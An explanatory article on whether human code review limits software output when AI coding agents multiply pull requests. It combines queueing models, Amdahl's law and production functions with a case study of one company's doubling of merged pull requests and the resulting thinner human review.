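# Code review as a limit on output when AI coding tools multiply pull requests

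## How a pull request becomes part of a codebase

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Its formal predecessor, the code inspection that Michael Fagan set out in 1976, brought authors and reviewers into one room to go through the code together. In the lighter modern version, reviewers open the change in a web tool when they get to it and comment next to the relevant lines. Most organizations had moved to this form by the time *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) described how Google does it.

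AI tools now write much of the code that arrives for review. If they let a team write twice as many changes, whether the team produces twice as much software depends on what happens to a change after it is written, and on what one counts as output. Some companies have made such a doubling an official goal. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked for twice the productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed that firm.

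### From the first commit to the release

Take an invented but ordinary case. An online shop rejects valid discount codes when customers type them in lower case, and an engineer sets out to fix it. She works on a branch, a separate line of the codebase where she can break things without disturbing anyone. On Monday at 10:00 she saves her first commit, which is a recorded snapshot of her edits with a short description. At 15:00 she thinks the fix is ready and opens a pull request: she packages the changes and asks the team to merge them into the shared code. (Google's engineers say "change" and users of the review tool Phabricator say "diff", but the steps are much the same.)

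Before anyone reviews a pull request, servers build the program with the author's changes, run the test suites and check the style. At Google, the author sees the results of automatic analyzers before she sends the change to anyone, and a failed check blocks it unless she explicitly overrides the block. A large company can run many checks. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists builds for several kinds of processor, performance experiments and even a trial deployment inside the company. Any of these can fail, sometimes because the test itself is faulty, and then an engineer has to find out why.

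The pull request then waits for a human reviewer, whom the author may choose or a tool may suggest. On Tuesday at 11:00, a colleague leaves the first comment, saying that the fix works for codes that customers type but not for codes in links from marketing emails. The author uploads a revised version at 14:00, and the tests run again. The colleague approves it on Wednesday at 10:00. At Google, one approval is usually enough if it covers both ownership of the files and what the company calls readability, meaning that the code follows its conventions.

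Approved code still has to be merged into the shared codebase. Some tools merge it automatically once the conditions are met, which is the default in Gerrit, a review system that many open-source projects use. In Phabricator, an approved change can wait indefinitely until somebody starts the merge by hand. In the example, the author merges on Wednesday at 13:00. Customers can't get the discount by typing a code in lower case until the shop's next release goes out the following Monday at 09:00.

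Many pull requests are never merged, because a reviewer rejects them or the author abandons them. A rejected pull request can also be reopened. *Pull Request Latency Explained* (2021) lists reopening among the normal states, along with submission, review, closing and merging.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Every event in this story leaves a timestamp, and studies of review speed subtract one timestamp from another. He and colleagues divide the total into a coding phase, a "pickup" phase and a "review lead" phase. Applied to the discount fix, their measures give these figures:

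| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding time | First commit, Monday 10:00 | Pull request opened, Monday 15:00 | 5 |
| Time to first review (pickup) | Pull request opened, Monday 15:00 | First human review or comment, Tuesday 11:00 | 20 |
| Time in review (review lead) | First human review or comment, Tuesday 11:00 | Merge or close, Wednesday 13:00 | 26 |
| Total cycle time | First commit, Monday 10:00 | Merge or close, Wednesday 13:00 | 51 |

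So the same small fix took 20, 26 or 51 hours. These are calendar hours and include two nights.

Other researchers start or stop counting at different points. Kudrjavets and colleagues start when the author publishes the change, which gives 43 hours to acceptance and 46 to merging. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, has used "time to merge" for the span from the first commit, which gives 51 hours. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up!*, describe review as everything between the opening of a pull request and its merging or closing, which would make "time in review" 46 hours where He and colleagues get 26. Two papers can therefore report very different review times for identical behaviour, so their figures can't be usefully compared without checking when each measurement starts and ends.

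Bots can also distort these measurements. If an automated reviewer comments one minute after the pull request opens and that comment counts as the first review, the measured wait for a reviewer falls from 20 hours to one minute, and nearly all of the waiting moves into the review phase. He and colleagues and Kudrjavets and colleagues both exclude bots from this measurement. Closing times have a similar problem, because a bot may do the merging, or a rule may close branches that nobody has touched for a while. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) therefore does not call the time from creation to closing a decision time, since the records do not show whether anyone decided.

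None of these measures shows how much work a review takes. The 26 hours in review may include only half an hour of the reviewer's attention. To estimate the work, Sadowski and colleagues had to log what developers did in the review tool and elsewhere. They counted consecutive actions on the same change as one session if no gap exceeded ten minutes. Few studies have such detailed records.

It also matters which part of the 51 hours AI shortens. If a tool had written the discount fix in ten minutes, the total would have dropped to a little over 46 hours, because the wait and the review would have taken just as long. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, addresses the separate question of how many such fixes one reviewer can handle in a week.

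### What a reviewer does that a test does not

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) report that developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their leading reason for reviewing code, but they also gave others. Reviewers tidy the code so that the next person can read it, propose better designs, and sometimes ask whether the change should exist in this form at all. They also learn what their colleagues are building, and authors learn from reviewers, although some reviewers now report that they learn less from AI-written changes. An early Google employee introduced review there so that developers would write code others could understand and more than one person would know each part of it.

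Review also determines who is responsible for a change. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes it as a way of spreading responsibility within a team, and notes that a tool can do some of the judging but can't take any of the responsibility. According to *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), peers share some of the accountability for code, but when a large language model does the reviewing, the individual engineer is accountable and has to decide which of the model's comments to trust. Organizations disagree about how much this matters. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, the volunteer-built operating system, and OWASP, a software security body, require human review of every pull request. The company StrongDM gives its AI agents the opposite rule, that humans must not review the code.

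A team short of reviewers cannot solve the problem simply by hiring competent programmers, because most of the effort in a review goes into understanding the change, which depends on knowing the code around it. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that a small change in an unfamiliar file can require reading far more code than the change contains. Reviewers who own the files often skip the description, go straight to the lines that matter and catch subtler problems, while people who do not know the files tend to look for obvious bugs and formatting slips. In the discount example, the useful comment came from someone who remembered that codes can also arrive through a link, which the changed lines did not show.

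That kind of knowledge builds up slowly, partly through reviewing itself. Google's tool for suggesting reviewers favours people who have recently edited or reviewed the files, so teams have to add newcomers, who have no such history, by hand. A new colleague with a good AI tool may open pull requests in the first week but will probably need much longer to be able to judge other people's. Bacchelli and Bird note that when the author is the only expert on a piece of code, there is no suitable reviewer.

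Researchers can rarely observe how well a reviewer understood a change, so studies rely on the records that reviews leave. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes at least one written comment. An approval without any comment is a silent approval. The distinction is useful but rough. One reviewer may read forty lines carefully, find nothing wrong and approve silently, while another may write three comments about spacing and miss a security hole, which is close to what one senior developer at Microsoft complained about. The label is therefore weak evidence of how carefully any single pull request was reviewed. A large shift from comments to silent approvals across thousands of pull requests is stronger evidence that review has become less careful, though smaller or simpler changes could also produce one. Review coverage, the share of pull requests that get any review,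 is an even coarser measure, and it is meaningful only if the study says whether machine reviews count.

### Coding assistants and coding agents

Two kinds of AI tool contribute code to this process. A coding assistant suggests code as an engineer types, such as the rest of a function she has started, and she accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as "make discount codes work in lower case". *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes an action, software carries it out, for example by editing a file or running the tests, and the result goes back to the model. The loop repeats until the task counts as complete. The agent can then open the pull request itself.

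Assistants came first, and GitHub Copilot was already familiar by 2024. Agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex emerged as a category in the first half of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by mid-October 2025, and *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) described agents as ubiquitous in its sample of newly created projects.

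The border between the two is not sharp, since one product may offer both. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) instead divides the tools into three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside a developer, and autonomous agents. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung, 2026) uses "assistant" in another sense, for tools that leave the direction of the work with a human, and counts Claude Code among them. More usefully, it treats starting a pull request and authorizing its merge as separate powers, so an agent can have the first without the second.

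Researchers also need a way to tell whether AI wrote a piece of code. Agents tend to leave marks, such as signing commits as co-author, but an accepted suggestion from an assistant looks the same as code a person typed. *Testing with Coding Agents* counts a pull request as "human-authored" if it has no detectable traces of an agent, so AI may still have written some of it. He and colleagues rely on a label that the company attaches to pull requests it attributes to AI. The two methods could classify the same pull request differently.

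### What counts as output

A claim that programmers produce twice as much should specify the unit. Researchers have used at least six, listed here from the writing of code to its delivery: lines of code, commits, pull requests opened, pull requests merged, issues resolved (an issue is a recorded bug or request) and releases, the versions that reach users. Demirer and colleagues call this kind of sequence a production hierarchy. The earlier units are easy to count because the version control system records them automatically. The later ones are more informative about software that somebody can use, but the records are often missing or in another system. The company data available to He and colleagues, for example, included neither issue tracker nor release records.

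A rise in one measure of output may not lead to a rise in the next, for ordinary reasons. The line count goes up when a tool writes wordier code for the same function, and a good repair may delete more lines than it adds. The number of commits depends on habit. One engineer saves every few minutes, another once a day, and an agent might save after every step. An author can split one pull request into three. A pull request is merged only if someone accepts it, so the merged count reflects the reviewers as well as the authors. For this reason, He and colleagues count the pull requests that developers author in their main estimates.

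Counts of merged pull requests can also include the same feature more than once. If a team merges a feature, reverts it the next day because it broke the checkout page and then merges a corrected version, it has merged three pull requests and gained one feature. One issue may need five pull requests, and many pull requests are not tied to any issue. A team that releases every Monday makes about four releases a month whether each contains ten changes or a hundred. If a team deploys every merge, its release count is in effect its merge count.

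A hypothetical team opens 50 pull requests a month, merges 40, resolves 20 issues and ships four releases. A year after adopting agents, it opens 100, merges 80, resolves 24 issues and still ships four releases. Its managers can truthfully say that output has doubled in merged pull requests, but a customer waiting for a particular bug fix may have noticed little change. A flat count can also hide a real gain if pull requests have grown larger or each release now contains more. Counts are even harder to interpret when merged pull requests are a public target, because people then have a reason to produce more of them.

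Review could limit how much code a team merges, how much of it a human reads carefully before it merges, or how much finished software reaches users. One can increase without the others. A company that lets a machine approve routine changes may quickly lift the limit on merging, while its engineers read no more code than before. Even if reviewers keep up with every pull request, a company may still ship nothing extra, because the delay is in release testing or in deciding what to build.

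## How a fixed reviewing capacity can limit output

Suppose a team reviews every pull request before merging it, and its reviewers can get through 50 a day. The team then merges as many as its programmers write, up to 50. If the programmers go from writing 30 a day to 45, merges rise by half, but if they go from 50 to 100, merges do not rise at all. This is an example of Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints from operations management, in which speeding up any step other than the bottleneck does not increase final output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) lists code review as one reason individual programmers can get faster while their organizations do not.

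This model predicts that merges rise with the amount of code written until reviewers reach capacity, then level off. It leaves out the time spent waiting for review, and it assumes that reviewers work the same way no matter how many pull requests are waiting.

### Queues near the limit

Little's law links the average number of items in a queueing system (L), the rate at which they arrive (λ) and the average time each spends there (W): L = λW. If 40 pull requests arrive a day and each takes half a day from opening to decision, 20 are open on average. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. On a plot of the number of open items against time, the area under the curve is the total time the items spent open. Dividing that area by the length of the period gives L, and dividing it by the number of items gives W.

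The law holds whatever order reviewers work in, even if arrivals bunch up on some days. But it is exact only for a past period. A manager can't use it to predict how long the waits will be if arrivals double, because that depends on how close the reviewers are to their limit.

For a forecast one needs a model of the queue. In the simplest, average time in the system is 1/(capacity − arrivals). Ten reviewers who each handle five pull requests a day have a capacity of 50, which gives these results:

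| Arrivals per day | Capacity in use | Average time from opening to decision | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.04 day | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 day | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day | 49 |
| 80 | Demand is 160% of capacity | No stable average | Grows by 30 a day |

If the number of new pull requests rises from 40 to 48 a day, each takes five times as long to get through review, although the reviewers still keep up. At 80 a day they fall behind, and after ten working days 300 pull requests are waiting. The reviewers would then need six working days to reach a new one.

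The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random around a steady average, and that most reviews are short while a few run long. It also treats the ten reviewers as one very fast reviewer, which makes the times too short. If each review occupies one person for a fifth of a day, the average times are about 0.24 day at 40 arrivals a day and 0.63 day at 48, and the limit is still 50.

Assuming that anybody can review anything is less harmless. If half of the 40 daily pull requests touch the payment code and only two of the ten reviewers know it, those two receive 20 a day but can review only ten between them. Their queue keeps growing while their colleagues have time to spare. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) make the same point about their model in *Queue & AI*, noting that the scarce resource is usually a small group of senior people and that headcount overstates it.

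The simple formula also assumes that finished work never comes back. Bartolucci and Vivo drop that assumption. In their model a team handles tasks either entirely by hand or by checking an AI draft, and some errors escape the check and return later as repair work. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is then the product of three terms:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average handling time

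Here ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In one of the paper's examples, manual work takes an hour per task with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts lead to repairs later, which brings the average to 0.85 hour and raises c² from 0.10 to 1.25. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 0.55 hour for the manual team and 0.71 hour for the AI-assisted team, even though the AI-assisted team spends less time per task. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the manual team has the longer wait, about 5 hours compared with 3.1, because it is close to overload and any time saved per task shortens the wait a great deal.

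Both comparisons hold the number of tasks constant, but coding agents tend to change it. If the team adopts AI and also goes from one task every two hours to nine every ten hours, its wait rises from 0.55 hours under manual work to 3.1 hours. AI would appear to have caused the congestion, although the team would have waited even longer if it had tried to do all of that work by hand.

### Bounds on the gain from faster writing

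Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only one part of a process gets faster. *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) dealt with computers that split a calculation among many processors. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If writing code takes 30% of a team's total time, a tool that doubles writing speed makes the whole process 1.18 times faster, and a tool that makes writing ten times faster makes it 1.37 times faster. If writing took no time at all, the process would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times faster. Writing took 5 of the 51 hours spent on the discount-code fix, so no coding tool could have made the whole fix more than about 1.11 times faster.

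If the 30% is a share of calendar time, it limits how much sooner one change can be finished but not the number of changes, since an engineer can have several in progress. If it is a share of people's working hours, it does limit the number, but the team reaches 1.43 times its old output only if everyone who used to write code can take up the remaining work, including review. If they can't, and reviewers were already fully occupied, output doesn't rise at all, so Amdahl's figure is the optimistic end of the range.

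*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the formula to AI-assisted work. The part that stays slow is the share of decisions that a person has to make because an agent can't predict them from what it already knows. If that share is 20%, the work can become at most five times faster, however many agents are used. Liang also cites Gustafson's law, a well-known counterpoint from computing, which holds that people with more machines often take on larger problems rather than just finishing the old ones sooner. A software team may likewise use agents on routine jobs that nobody had time for, which raises its output by some measures while its hardest projects take as long as before.

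Economists use a more flexible version of the same idea. In the "weak-link" hypothesis, a chain of tasks is limited by those that people still do at their old speed. As Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts it, computers can invert matrices very fast, but humans must still decide which matrix to invert. Demirer and colleagues apply this to software with a constant-elasticity production function. At each stage, the output of the stage before (x) combines with effort at this stage (e):

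y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight α sets how much each input counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is high, a team with plenty of code can get by with little review, but when σ is low it needs both. As σ approaches zero, the function approaches y = min(x, e), the model at the start of this section.

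Now let AI multiply the code arriving at a stage by A while human effort there stays the same. Output at that stage grows by a factor of [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where θ is the percentage by which output rises when code rises by one percent. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if code doubles | Output if code rises tenfold | Output if code is unlimited |
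|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.25 | 1.21 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.33 times | No limit |

The table includes a row for an elasticity of 0.25 because Demirer and colleagues arrive at that value from data on GitHub developers. At 0.25, almost all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling.

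Several stages in a row shrink the gain further. With an elasticity of 0.25 and the same θ at every stage, doubling the code raises output by 21% after one stage, 9% after two and 4% after three. The first human stage reduces the gain the most. A tool that helps at a later stage, such as preparing a release, can therefore add more finished software than a much more powerful tool for writing code.

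It follows that measured gains should fall from code to pull requests to releases, a second prediction that data can test. But such a fall would not show that review is responsible, since any stage with fixed human effort produces it. Demirer and colleagues derive these results while holding human effort at the later stages constant, and acknowledge that developers would in practice reallocate their time.

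### What a team can do with too many pull requests

If a team of ten reviewers receives 80 pull requests a day but can handle only 50, someone will change something within a year. Each possible change shows up differently in the records. In the table, latency is the time from opening to merging, and coverage is the share of merged pull requests that a human reviewed.

| Response | Merges | Latency | Comments | Human review coverage |
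|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | Flat at capacity | Keeps rising | Unchanged per pull request | Unchanged |
| Move people to review | Rise with the number of reviewers | Steady once there are enough reviewers | Unchanged per pull request | Unchanged |
| Read less carefully | Rise | Steady or shorter | Fewer, with more silent approvals | Unchanged |
| Let some changes pass without human review | Rise | Very short for those changes, unchanged for the rest | Fewer overall, unchanged where humans review | Falls |
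| Submit fewer changes | Flat at or below capacity | Steady | Unchanged per pull request | Unchanged |

When reviewers can't keep up, a growing queue is the easiest effect to recognize, as long as somebody counts the open pull requests. Average latency is a poor substitute because researchers usually calculate it only from merged pull requests, which leaves out those still in the queue. Some of those will never merge because their authors give up or the surrounding code changes in the meantime.

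Clearing the queue by moving people to review takes more reviewers than one might expect. Sixteen reviewers would exactly match 80 arrivals, but the average wait would still not be stable, and getting it back to 0.1 day takes 18. If agents do most of the writing, the extra eight reviewers may have the time. The calculator *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* includes this kind of shift, with researchers spending less of their time on coding when code and other work are complements. However, people with free hours may not know the files. When a team responds this way, the same people open fewer pull requests of their own and review more of other people's, which the table does not show.

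Less careful reading is harder to detect, because it can make the usual figures look better. If the ten reviewers spend half as long on each pull request, their capacity rises to 100 a day. With 80 arrivals, the average time is then 0.05 day, half what it was when only 40 arrived. Merges have doubled, and every change still has a human approval.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a diligent, rested reviewer may let drafts through unread. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm from a missed error will check only drafts that look risky enough. In their model the threshold is θ/(κK), where θ is the value of a minute of reviewer time (unrelated to the θ of the production function), κ is how quickly checking uncovers errors, and K is the harm from a missed error. When the queue gets longer, θ rises and so does the threshold.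 In one calculation, making risky drafts more common raises the threshold from a perceived error risk of about 11% to about 33%, so a draft that the reviewer thinks has a 30% chance of being wrong now goes through unread. These figures come from chosen parameters, not observed reviewers, but the direction of the effect can be tested. Comments per pull request should fall when the queue is long, and they should fall first on changes that look routine.

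Merging some pull requests without review affects the average time in another way. By Little's law, the overall average is the average for each group of pull requests, weighted by the group's share of arrivals. Suppose the team had 48 arrivals a day and an average time of 0.5 day. It now has 80 arrivals a day, of which 48 still go to reviewers and 32 merge at once by rule. The overall average drops to 0.3 day, though no review is any faster. A similar pattern appeared at the company that He and colleagues followed, where total cycle times came down again while substantively reviewed pull requests stayed slow.

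The last response is to hold changes back. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns the review of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, considers a strict cap on reviewing time. If people want to submit more each year and the backlog must stay bounded, the share of changes admitted has to keep falling, in proportion to capacity divided by demand. A team that can review 48 changes admits 60% of them when demand is 80 and 30% when demand is 160. Such a team looks healthy in its review records because the excess is in branches that nobody submitted and tasks that nobody gave to an agent. Bundling several changes into one pull request can look the same from outside, but reviewers still have as much to read.

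Longer waits are weak evidence that review caps output, since merges still rise by 20% when arrivals go from 40 to 48, even though latency rises fivefold. Steady waits are also weak evidence that there is no cap, because reviewers may have kept up by reading less. Telling these cases apart requires data on merges, open pull requests, comments and coverage, and preferably the size of the changes, for the same team over the same period. Real companies will also respond in several of these ways at once. The clearest evidence against a limit would be a team whose pull requests double without a doubling of reviewers' hours, while comments and coverage hold up for changes of similar size and difficulty.

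### The objection that capacity is not fixed

These figures assume that reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a day. That capacity is the reviewers' total time divided by the time one review takes, and tools can shorten each review. If a tool that explains the change or checks routine points cuts the time per review by 40%, ten reviewers can handle about 83 pull requests a day, enough to keep up with the 80 that arrive. With a cut of less than 37.5%, the backlog would keep growing. Demirer and colleagues represent this with a parameter for the amount of AI output that one unit of human reviewing effort can cover. They treat the limiting case, where the output needs no review, as full automation.

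Splitting large pull requests into smaller ones may also save reviewers' time, but only if large changes take disproportionately long to understand or smaller ones need fewer rounds of correction. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites a regression in which review time increases with the size of the pull request, but that alone does not show that splitting helps. If each half of a change takes half as long to review, the total work is the same, plus the effort of getting into the subject twice.

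Better tests are a stronger case because they can replace reading. Liang assumes that checking grows in proportion to output, and that better agents only lower the effort per unit. His simulations reproduce this result, but he says they illustrate his assumptions rather than prove them. He also identifies an exception, since formal proofs or automated tests might stop the human effort of verification from growing with output. Somebody still has to specify what the code should do. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the mixed results on coding assistants, with gains where checking is easy and losses where it is difficult. If that is right, review would limit output much less for a well-tested library than for a payment system whose rules are mostly unwritten.

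Reviewing capacity can also fall, because changes that look fine but are subtly wrong take longer to check, and the same people have to repair them. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking and repairing its work takes less human time, on average, than doing the task by hand. With their example figures, a team that can do one task an hour by hand but receives 1.1 would have to use AI for about 61% of its tasks to stop the queue from growing. If it receives 1.2, the queue grows even if the team uses AI for every task.

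## One company that doubled its pull requests

The 28 months of company records that He and colleagues studied cover both the code programmers wrote and how their colleagues reviewed it. The company sells an online customer support platform to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. The oldest part of its code, written in Ruby, dates from 2012. Engineers have since added services in TypeScript, Python and Go, and between 2024 and 2026 the codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines.

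Developers at the company could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit. The usage logs cover Cursor from February 2025 and Claude Code from July 2025, and Claude Code soon became the main tool. The average developer who opened pull requests used $42 worth of Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 worth in April 2026.

The chief technology officer announced the June 2025 target of doubling merged pull requests in an email to all research and development staff. To study what followed, He and colleagues collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, excluding those opened by bots. The share they counted as AI-authored, based on the company's "created-by-ai" label, rose from almost nothing to about 90%, though they could not observe how the company applies the label.

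### Separating the tools from everything else that changed

Developers who adopted AI early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools, so comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's effect. He and colleagues instead use a difference-in-differences estimate. They measure how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtract the change over the same months among developers whose AI use did not change.

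Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before she starts using AI and 26 afterwards, a rise of 30%. If colleagues whose use of AI did not change opened 10% more over the same period, the estimated effect of her tools is a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18. The design is "staggered" because people began using AI in different months, and the researchers align them by starting month rather than by the date of the target. They kept the 564 developers active in at least three months. According to the tool logs, 451 of them used AI at some point and 113 never did.

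The method works only if output would have changed in the same way in both groups without AI. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted the tools, which supports that assumption. But something else could have raised output at the same time as adoption. For example, a developer might decide to take the target seriously and install Claude Code in the same week. He et al. reply that the 113 non-users faced the same target. That weakens the objection, but people who ignored the tools may have ignored the target too.

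Thirty-six of the non-users did use some AI, since each opened at least one pull request with the AI label. When the researchers count those 36 as users and move the starting dates of some others forward, the estimated effect of adoption rises from 42% to 51%.

### How much output rose

In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. (Tables in the supplement give 43.4, which makes little difference.) The official target concerned merged pull requests per engineer. By that count, including months in which an engineer produced nothing, the increase was 2.31 times. The company therefore reached its target on either measure, but how much of the increase came from AI is less certain:

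| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Average active developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| The 246 developers active throughout the whole period | 2.3 times |
| Estimated gain at April 2026 usage, with one control for the period after the target | 1.72 times |
| Estimated gain at April 2026 usage, with a control for every calendar month | 1.46 times |
| Average gain over all months after adoption, with one control | 1.42 times |
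| Average gain over all months after adoption, with monthly controls | 1.22 times |
| Average gain, Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator | 1.18 times, not statistically significant |
| Average gain, Borusyak imputation estimator | 1.14 times, borderline |

He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their conservative figure. Controlling for each calendar month removes anything that raised or lowered output across the company that month, such as a hiring wave, a quiet December or a general push to meet the target. It may also remove some of AI's effect. For example, if automatic approval let everyone merge faster in early 2026, the monthly control would remove that gain.

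The gain came gradually. Under the monthly controls, developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they first adopted AI. The rest of the increase to 1.46 times was associated with accumulated use, measured by the number of AI-written lines a developer had produced up to the month before. This association is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because a developer who ships a lot for any reason also produces more AI-written lines. A separate month-by-month estimate, which controlled only for the target, put the gain at 1.51 times after three months with the tools, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine.

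The last two rows of the table use methods that economists developed for staggered adoption. In the simpler version, somebody who adopted AI in March can serve as a comparison for somebody who adopts in October, which distorts the result if the March adopter's output is still climbing because of AI. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator compares adopters only with people who have not adopted yet. The Borusyak estimator uses observations from before adoption to predict what each adopter would have done without the tools. Both give smaller gains, and the Callaway–Sant'Anna gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. He et al. explain that output also rose steeply in early 2026 among people who had not adopted, and that these methods treat all of that rise as a general time trend. They argue that this understates an effect that grows with use.

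This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why people without the tools also sped up. Some of them were using AI that the logs missed. The company's easier path to approval or the approaching deadline may have helped too. There is good evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, though the evidence for the size of the increase is poor. Better models may also have contributed, since three new ones came out during the study. The researchers tested for a jump after each release, but they found an equally large one in August 2025, when no model had come out, so the data cannot separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

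The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. Agents may handle old code less well, or fewer people may be able to review it. The gain was similar from junior to principal engineers. It was largest for managers, at 86%, and many of them had written little code before.

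### Whether the extra pull requests were extra work

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Pull requests should have become smaller if developers had raised the count by splitting their changes on a large scale. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, the researchers' model gives about 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and about 2.2 times as many changed lines.

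Size alone can't show whether developers were splitting their changes, because AI tends to write wordier code, and half of a wordy change can be longer than a whole change used to be. Pull requests grew at other companies too. DX, a vendor of developer analytics, reported in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) that the median for a group of its customers rose from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 lines in June 2026. The number of files is a better check, since someone who splits a change will usually spread its files over several pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, files per pull request hardly changed.

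The case against splitting is weaker for the first jump in output than for the long climb that followed. With a control for every calendar month, adoption raised the number of pull requests by about 15% in this part of the analysis, but it raised the number of changed lines by only about 6%, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Line counts vary a lot from month to month, so a real increase could easily be hidden.

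According to an estimate by He and colleagues, working more days explains at most about a fifth of the increase. The average developer was active on 14.1 days a month before the target and on about 15 in April 2026, while pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. The estimate is an upper limit because a developer who opens more pull requests leaves more timestamps, and so appears active on more days even without working longer.

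That fifth accounts for extra days but not for longer days. The time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day rose from 4.7 to 5.6 hours, and activity outside the developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of all events. These figures also overstate the change, because more frequent actions would lengthen the recorded day even if working hours stayed the same. Even without correcting for this, it would be hard to explain a doubling of output by less than an extra hour a day.

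The researchers sorted the pull requests by title and branch name to see what the added ones contained. At April 2026 usage, developers opened an estimated 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features, 2.6 times as many for bug fixes and 1.9 times as many for maintenance such as dependency updates and tests. Developers therefore probably didn't meet the target with routine updates. But a third of all titles fitted no category, and AI tools write more consistent titles than people do, so some of the growth in features and fixes may come from clearer labelling. Bug fixes are also ambiguous evidence of progress, because they may repair either long-standing problems for customers or faults that an agent recently introduced.

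### What reviewers did with three times the volume

The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster than the number per developer, to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, because the number of active developers also rose. The number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier level. He and colleagues calculate from these figures that the load per reviewer doubled.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of active developers grew about 1.5 times, as did the number of reviewers. The company therefore did not meet the extra demand by having a larger share of its engineers review. The doubled load per reviewer includes pull requests that no human reviewed. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose only about 1.6 times.

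Automated tools reviewed much of the rest. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and passed the share with a human review soon after the June 2025 target. Late in the period, the company also began to have AI review some changes and to approve them automatically, without waiting for a person.

Human reviews became thinner as well. Substantive reviews (those with a written comment) fell from about 39% to about 21% of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed at roughly half. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, and gave about twice as many silent approvals as before. (The researchers use the median because a few very active reviewers distort the average.)

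These percentages look like a collapse in careful review, but they are shares of a total that had tripled. He and colleagues do not convert them into numbers of pull requests. Doing so for every 100 pull requests at the start gives the following, with silent approvals calculated as whatever remains of the human-reviewed share:

| | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
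| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With silent human approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Merged | 91 | 264 | 2.9 times |

The second row is 3.1 × 21/39, or about 1.7. The number of substantively reviewed pull requests therefore grew by roughly as much as the number of reviewers, while merges nearly tripled. Per reviewer, pull requests with written comments rose by about a tenth and those approved without comment nearly doubled, which agrees well with the separate figures for the median reviewer.

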